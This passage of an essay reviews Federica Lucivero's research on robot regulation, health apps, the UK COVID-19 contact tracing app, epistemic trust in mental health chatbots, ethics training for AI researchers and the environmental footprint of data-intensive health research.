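People also need to know what the rules are. Robots are unlikely to come with a full list of what users can do with them, so users will have to find out by trial and error. Once a rule is enforced automatically, people may even forget that it is a rule. The authors fear that this could weaken the moral sense behind data protection law, for example, if machines handled privacy so smoothly that nobody thought about it.

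The most fundamental objection comes from the legal scholar Roger Brownsword, who argues that people should be able to do the right thing for the right reasons. A metro passenger can't choose to be honest at a turnstile as tall as a person, because the only way in is with a valid ticket. If machines enforced enough rules this way, people would have fewer chances to act morally. An off switch doesn't help much, because it leaves the user with a robot that does nothing.

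The earlier distinction between regulation by robots and in robots is useful here, although the six authors do not apply it to Brownsword's argument. A care robot that locks the drinks cabinet takes a moral choice away from its user, while a street-cleaning robot that can't run a red light takes none away from anyone. The same code can also regulate both the robot and a person. A car programmed to stay within the speed limit complies with the law itself and also prevents its owner from speeding, even to get someone to hospital. Brownsword's objection is much stronger where the code restrains a person, and an override like the one on the cooker would partly answer it.

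Designers also face a practical limit on how much law they can put into code. Much of the law is open-textured, meaning that its terms leave room for judgement in each case. Designers can make a robot blur faces or delete recordings after use, but they can't easily program it to process data "fairly". CORDIS reports the same limit for contracts, where the law may require the parties to act reasonably.

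EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, although they can explicitly consent to them. Leenes and colleagues ask whether a patient should consent to each important decision by a care robot or just once, when someone sets it up. Asking every time would satisfy the strictest reading of the law but make the robot almost useless. Visitors may also need to consent, and it is unclear who can do so for a child.

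Leenes and colleagues conclude that coding data protection law could in theory improve its enforcement, but that nobody has yet shown that this is feasible. This conclusion is more cautious than the 2015 article's case for regulation by design. The two positions are compatible, because a robot that works among people has to follow some rules even if its designers can't program all of them.

### Do the remedies work?

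The authors' main remedy is to base regulation on the rights and values that European countries share, especially those in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Because the Charter protects older and disabled people and the right to health care, they argue that regulators have good reason to encourage prostheses and care robots. This approach helps to set priorities between technologies, but is less useful for designing a particular one. The shared values include both the safety and the freedom of the man with dementia, but do not determine how to weigh one against the other. The authors observe that governments constantly make such trade-offs and tend to favour security.

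They also recommend soft law, such as technical standards and voluntary codes of conduct, because it is easy to apply across borders and quick to update. However, private bodies often write these rules with little democratic control, and companies may follow only the ones that suit them. The authors recognise that this is close to the problem of the DVD codes, and conclude that soft law should only supplement a framework of rights.

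Leenes and colleagues also propose responsible research and innovation as a remedy, which involves stakeholders while a technology is still in development. They hope that constant reflection will help to avoid Collingridge's dilemma about when to intervene. It can probably make the dilemma less severe by giving regulators more than one chance to act, but it does not supply the knowledge they lack early on or make later changes easy. Powerful participants can also decide how the group defines the problem, a criticism that Leenes and colleagues report but do not really answer.

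Finally, they want regulation to be more flexible, with regular reviews and clauses that make a law expire unless legislators renew it. The EU's revision of its rules on medical devices is a good argument for this. It began in 2008 and was still awaiting final approval when they wrote, and in their view it paid too little attention to protecting implants from hackers. But they concede that a law that can be revised often gives companies less certainty, and that industry may capture a process in which it takes part.

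Liability law tries both to make products safer and to compensate victims. Leenes and colleagues suggest separating these aims, which is the article's most convincing and most specific proposal. Strict technical standards would deal with safety before a product goes on sale, and an insurance or compensation scheme would pay people who still got hurt. Manufacturers would have a clearer idea of their costs, and victims would not have to bear the losses. Innovation and protection would still conflict, because somebody must set the standards and fund the scheme. The article's proposals on autonomy and techno-regulation are less concrete and mostly describe how to hold the discussion.

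### The European Parliament and the AI Act

In its resolution of 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose common definitions of smart robots, to set criteria for registering advanced ones and to consider creating a European agency for robotics and AI. RoboLaw had some influence on the resolution. Mady Delvaux-Stehres, the MEP responsible for the report behind it, said in an interview with Weng (2016), *A European perspective on robot law*, that the project's outcome "laid the cornerstone of our work". She was speaking about RoboLaw as a whole and did not mention Lucivero.

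Her remark came years before the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, so it can't support a similar claim about that law. The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force".

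## Health data, medical AI and their environmental cost

Lucivero's next subject, at King's, was health apps and wearable sensors. The slow revision of Europe's rules on medical devices, which Leenes and colleagues had criticised, mattered here too, because it was often unclear whether the rules covered these technologies. Her project, "Health on the Move", had a European fellowship grant of about €222,000. According to CORDIS, it aimed to assess how mobile technologies would "shape and be shaped by the current system of values in healthcare". Lucivero later told the Ethox Centre that she had always been interested in how digital technologies change "our standards and what we value" in health care and research.

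The project included 25 interviews about Patient Access, an app that lets patients book GP appointments, manage prescriptions and read their notes and blood test results. Promoters of digital health often claim that such access empowers patients. According to CORDIS's summary of the results, the interviews gave this claim little support, because patients had very little room to act and their care depended on relationships with other people. Lucivero concluded that trust is central to digital health, but that doctors' trust in patients matters more than patients' trust in the technology. The interviews were with patients, and doctors might describe the relationship differently.

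### When is a health app medical?

In *The lifestylisation of healthcare?* (2015), Lucivero and Prainsack compared health apps with genetic tests that companies sell directly to consumers. Both give people information about their health and advice on how to live, and both fall between medical products and ordinary consumer goods.

The American company 23andMe began selling genetic tests online in 2007. Customers posted a saliva sample and received risk scores for many diseases. When health authorities in New York and California objected the next year, the companies selling these tests replied that they only wanted to educate and entertain. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration ordered 23andMe to stop giving health-related results to new customers. The company complied but still let people download their genetic data, and other services that calculated health risks from this data appeared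 almost immediately.

Health apps raised the same difficulty in Europe, where a product's status as a medical device depended mainly on the purpose its manufacturer intended. A company could call its app a lifestyle product, but people might still use it for medical purposes. A woman with a fertility problem might show her doctor several years of menstrual cycle data on her phone, and the data would then need to be accurate. Legislators could treat such apps as consumer goods and risk people's safety, or treat them as medical devices and impose costs that small firms could not afford.

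Lucivero and Prainsack think regulators should accept that these products are hybrids. They also suggest that, if the rules exist to protect people from harm, what matters is how people actually use a product. They acknowledge that regulators must classify a product before anyone has used it, and ask whether a sample of test users could help. Lucivero had already met this problem with the Nanopil, and the article does not resolve it. The article also doesn't settle which rules a hybrid should follow, so the maker of a sleep-tracking app could not use it to work out whether the app needed certification.

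### The contact tracing app

In spring 2020 NHSX, the digital unit of Britain's health service, developed an app to alert people who had been near someone with COVID-19. Phones exchanged random codes over Bluetooth. When a user reported symptoms, the app sent data about that phone's contacts to a central database. Public health experts hoped to use the database to track the spread of the virus. Critics preferred a decentralised design based on software from Apple and Google, in which the codes mostly stayed on people's phones. The government halted the NHSX app's trial on the Isle of Wight in June and launched an app based on the Apple and Google software in September.

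In *Framing ethical issues associated with the UK COVID-19 contact tracing app*, Samuel and Lucivero (2022) studied the public debate using 234 newspaper articles about the app, 48 policy documents and interviews with eight people who had helped develop, govern or advise on the app. Privacy dominated the debate, usually presented as a choice between the two designs. Eight of the ten most prominent ethical issues in the newspapers concerned the app and only two the wider test-and-trace programme, although human contact tracers may ask for names and phone numbers.

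Samuel and Lucivero argue that this narrow debate hid broader concerns, including the app's effects on people's lives and the power of Apple and Google over public health policy. One interviewee imagined someone who gets an alert while delivering food to a sick neighbour and has no idea how accurate the alert is.

Several interviewees blamed the focus on privacy on a "privacy lobby". Samuel and Lucivero rightly say that their evidence cannot establish whether one existed, and they think earlier scandals over personal data may explain the focus. Their finding that the debate neglected social effects is less secure. When they coded the articles, they did not count as ethical issues such questions as whether people would use the app or respond to it, so they may have missed some discussion of its effects on society. They acknowledge that their definition of ethics is a limitation.

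### Trusting a chatbot

Lucivero's best-known recent article on AI, which concerns mental health chatbots, is also about trust. *Predicting Engagement With Conversational Agents in Mental Health Therapy* (2025) describes epistemic trust as the tendency to believe what someone communicates and to consider them a reliable source. According to *Mentalizing Without a Mind* (2025), this trust is important in psychotherapy because clients who feel understood come to see the therapist as a source of insight. They can then revise harmful expectations about relationships, which often go back to childhood.

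In *Human-Like Epistemic Trust?* (2025), Sedlakova, Lucivero and colleagues argue that a chatbot cannot meet the conditions for epistemic trust in therapy. Sweeney, in *Trusting Conversational Artificial Intelligence in Mental Healthcare Provision*, mentions responsibility as one condition that critics of trust in chatbots put forward. For example, a chatbot, unlike a therapist, can't be made to answer for bad advice. Sedlakova and colleagues therefore call for a "conceptual shift", so that talk of trusting a chatbot does not imply everything that trust in a therapist involves.

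How people understand that shift depends on what they think a chatbot is. One common account separates the abilities an AI system really has from those it only simulates. Another starts from the relationship between the system and its user. Sedlakova and colleagues try to combine the strengths of both by treating the chatbot as a fictional character. A character in a novel can move readers, and even teach them something, without their believing that the character exists. A user might similarly find a chatbot's sympathy helpful while knowing that nobody feels it. Sedlakova and colleagues want ethicists and designers to focus less on imitating people and more on what these systems do well or badly.

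The comparison is attractive, but a novel does not answer its reader's questions or advise her on her panic attacks. Someone in distress may also find it hard to keep the fiction in mind.

Lange (2026), in *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare*, accepts that epistemic trust is inappropriate here but points out that patients will treat a chatbot's answers as reasons anyway. He argues that they should give those answers as much weight as the system's demonstrated reliability deserves, but never let them replace their own reasoning, since therapy aims to develop self-knowledge and critical reflection. Lange's advice is more practical, although few patients could find out how reliable a chatbot is. Users also tend to treat chatbots as human over extended conversations, and he leaves open whether patients could follow his advice for long. That problem is at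 least as serious for the fictional character.

The University of Zurich describes the article as the last of six in Sedlakova's doctoral thesis, so the central idea may well be more hers than Lucivero's.

### Reviewing research and training researchers

Ethics committees are supposed to catch problems with medical AI while it is still research. In *Training Ethically Responsible AI Researchers*, Yuan, Vanea and colleagues (2020) point out that committees reviewing biomedical research often lack the technical expertise to judge AI, and that a company's own committee may have a conflict of interest.

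One response is to improve oversight. In *Ethics Review of AI research* (2025), Angeliki Kerasidou, Lucivero and others propose a way to review and revise existing governance structures. Yuan and colleagues, including Lucivero, mention recruiting data scientists to committees, training committee members and making company decisions more transparent. But they object that all these measures leave ethics to the committees, and they want researchers to learn to do some of the ethical work themselves.

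Their case study is Oxford's doctoral programme in health data science, whose students mostly come from mathematics, statistics and computer science. The students take lecture courses on data governance, responsible research and current topics in data ethics. In the first year they complete two group data challenges and two individual projects, and must assess the ethical impact of each. Halfway through the second year they present an ethics assessment of their doctoral research to supervisors and classmates.

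Lucivero helped organise the course on current topics. In one class, students discussed two cases adapted from real research projects and imagined themselves as the researchers. They did not have to agree on a solution. The aim was to trigger their "moral imagination", as in Lucivero's workshops with medical device developers.

The only results are reflections by two second-year students, Hang Yuan and Claudia Vanea, the paper's first two authors. One reflection follows ethical problems through the design, development and deployment of research. For example, a researcher who shares code on GitHub might accidentally include a password that exposes participants' data. The other arranges problems by how clear the answer is. The rules on consent for using identifiable data are well established. It is less clear whether researchers who find a disease by chance should tell the participant, but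 they should at least decide on a policy in advance and explain it when they ask for consent. The hardest example is a Stanford study that trained neural networks to identify sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. For such cases the students recommend "being reasonable", which combines ethical instinct, the informed agreement of peers, awareness of cultural norms and an effort to limit harm.

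These reflections show that two students could discuss ethics intelligently after a year of training, but not that the training was the reason or that it changed anyone's research. Yuan and colleagues admit that they will have to wait to see whether the students become responsible researchers. They also recognise that someone would have to check the quality of the training, which could bring back the problems with committees. "Being reasonable" has a similar weakness, since a research team that badly wants to publish may easily agree that its project is reasonable.

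### The footprint of Big Data

One of the students' examples was how to train models with less computing power, part of the environmental problem Lucivero had been studying since 2017. In *Big Data, Big Waste?*, Lucivero (2019) points out that data depend on buildings, servers, water and electricity. Data centres use energy to run and cool their machines, and keep diesel generators for power cuts. Making and discarding the hardware also pollutes. She sees three ethical concerns.

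People speak of data as if it had no physical existence. "The cloud" sounds light and harmless, and some commentators call data a "superabundant" resource. Lucivero thinks this language hides the environmental impact of storing photos or watching videos online, and encourages policymakers to assume that more data will always serve the public good. She recommends more accurate language and campaigns to make people aware of the impact. Her criticism of the metaphor is fair, but she gives no evidence that people who understand the cloud's physical infrastructure store less data.

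In 2014 a United Nations expert group recommended using data to promote sustainable development, for instance by tracking deforestation with satellites. The group discussed privacy and unequal access but overlooked the data's environmental footprint. Nine of the 17 development goals the UN adopted in 2015 refer to the environment, so a data project can advance some goals while working against others. Lucivero proposes requiring Big Data projects to assess their environmental impact, just as they already have to explain how they protect privacy.

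In *Sustainable biobanks*, Samuel, Lucivero and Lucassen (2022) consider the committees that decide who may use a biobank, a large store of human samples and health data. Such a committee might ask how much energy an applicant's AI system will use. This is Lucivero's most practical proposal, but it is hard to carry out because researchers' institutions currently lack the data and procedures needed to answer.

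The people who benefit from data are often not the ones who live with the pollution. In low- and middle-income countries, informal recyclers burn discarded devices to recover copper and gold. Lucivero also cites the anthropologist Asta Vonderau, who studied Facebook's move to northern Sweden and found that the highly automated industry offered local people few jobs. If storage becomes scarce, somebody will have to choose between health databases, stock market programs and social media when deciding what to delete. Lucivero does not want to leave these choices to industry and calls for a public discussion of the criteria, but she does not suggest an order of priority.

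### Do health benefits justify the cost?

Samuel and colleagues argue that the aim of saving lives now may lead people to overlook the risk that environmental damage poses to future lives. This is their answer to the objection that medical research is worth its footprint because it saves lives. Lucivero does not want to ban or discourage data-intensive research. She compares it to driving, which people continue to do while governments promote car-pooling and electric cars.

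This answer shows that a health benefit does not settle the matter, but it provides no way to weigh a benefit to patients today against harm several decades from now. Samuel and colleagues concede that biobanks cause only a tiny fraction of digital technology's environmental impact, and that this fraction is hard to estimate. The objection may well be right for a biobank that leads to better treatments.

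Lucivero has another answer that avoids the comparison. She thinks institutions should stop collecting data without planning how to use them, and patients would lose nothing if researchers deleted data that nobody will ever need. But it is hard to know which data those are. When UK Biobank recruited its 500,000 participants, analysing every participant's entire genome seemed very unlikely. A strict rule against keeping material without a plan could have ruled out some valuable research.

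### Efficiency and the rebound effect

A second objection is that better technology will shrink the footprint. Companies have moved servers to colder places, where they need less cooling, and Google announced in 2016 that it would reach 100% renewable energy the following year. Lucivero welcomes such changes but notes that they deal only with the power that keeps servers running and not, for example, with the disposal of hardware.

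Efficiency can also lead people to use more, which cancels some or all of the expected saving. This is called the rebound effect. Lucivero gives the example of teleworkers, who no longer drive to work but may use the free time to drive elsewhere, or spend the money saved on products that harm the environment.

As an invented example of how this could happen in research, suppose a biobank's computers use 1,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a month to run 1,000 analyses. New software halves the electricity per analysis, so the same work would take 500 kilowatt-hours. But because each analysis is now cheaper, researchers start running 1,600 a month, which takes 800 kilowatt-hours. The biobank saves 200 kilowatt-hours instead of 500, so the rebound effect has cancelled 60% of the expected saving. If researchers ran more than 2,000 analyses a month, the biobank would use more electricity than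 before.

Samuel and colleagues report that some experts expect efficiency to solve the problem, while others expect digital pollution to grow because lower costs will increase demand. Lucivero adds that environmental assessments too often leave out rebound effects, which depend on behaviour and are difficult to measure. These effects are a good reason not to count on the full saving, but they do not necessarily eliminate it, and in the invented example the new software was still worth installing.

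### PARIS-DE, SHADE and SHARE

Lucivero has pursued these questions in three larger collaborations. PARIS-DE, short for "Design Principles and Responsible Innovation for a Sustainable Digital Economy", studies how to make digital technology more sustainable. Lucivero leads work on a Digital Sustainability Framework meant to combine environmental evidence, the design of technology for its social setting and responsible innovation. According to her PARIS-DE profile, she will run workshops within the project and talk in depth with stakeholders, much as she did for plausibility assessment. The profile does not describe a finished framework.

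SHADE, the research hub Lucivero co-directs, looks for principles to guide sustainable digital health care in different parts of the world. According to King's College London, it combines philosophy, law and sociology with quantitative methods such as life cycle assessment, which follows a product's environmental effects from manufacture to disposal. Lucivero believes researchers should not export one country's standards to the rest of the world, and is looking for principles that apply generally but still fit local conditions. This will be difficult, because a country with very few doctors might reasonably accept a larger environmental footprint for a diagnostic system than a country with many.

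SHARE applies the same approach to health research. Lucivero leads it with Gabrielle Samuel and is responsible for developing ethical concepts and guidance. The team plans to gather qualitative data in many regions and then design practical resources with health researchers. King's lists SHARE as "Starting", and its descriptions of SHADE and SHARE contain aims and methods but no findings. Lucivero also co-wrote *Linking human and planetary health* (2026), an article on environmental sustainability and health care with Nancy Jecker as first author. The Big Data Institute does not connect the article with any of the three projects.

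SHARE's full title describes a move from "tool solutionism" to an approach that is "context sensitive, just, systems-focused and reflexive". The contrast suggests that tool solutionism is the belief that researchers can make their work sustainable just by adopting the right tool, such as a calculator for the carbon footprint of an analysis. Lucivero told the Ethox Centre that she likes to think of these tools as technologies and to study them with the philosophy of technology. Researchers can use a calculator to choose a more efficient method, but not to decide whether the analysis is worth running or to find out who will live near the discarded hardware. And if each analysis takes fewer resources, they may run more of them.
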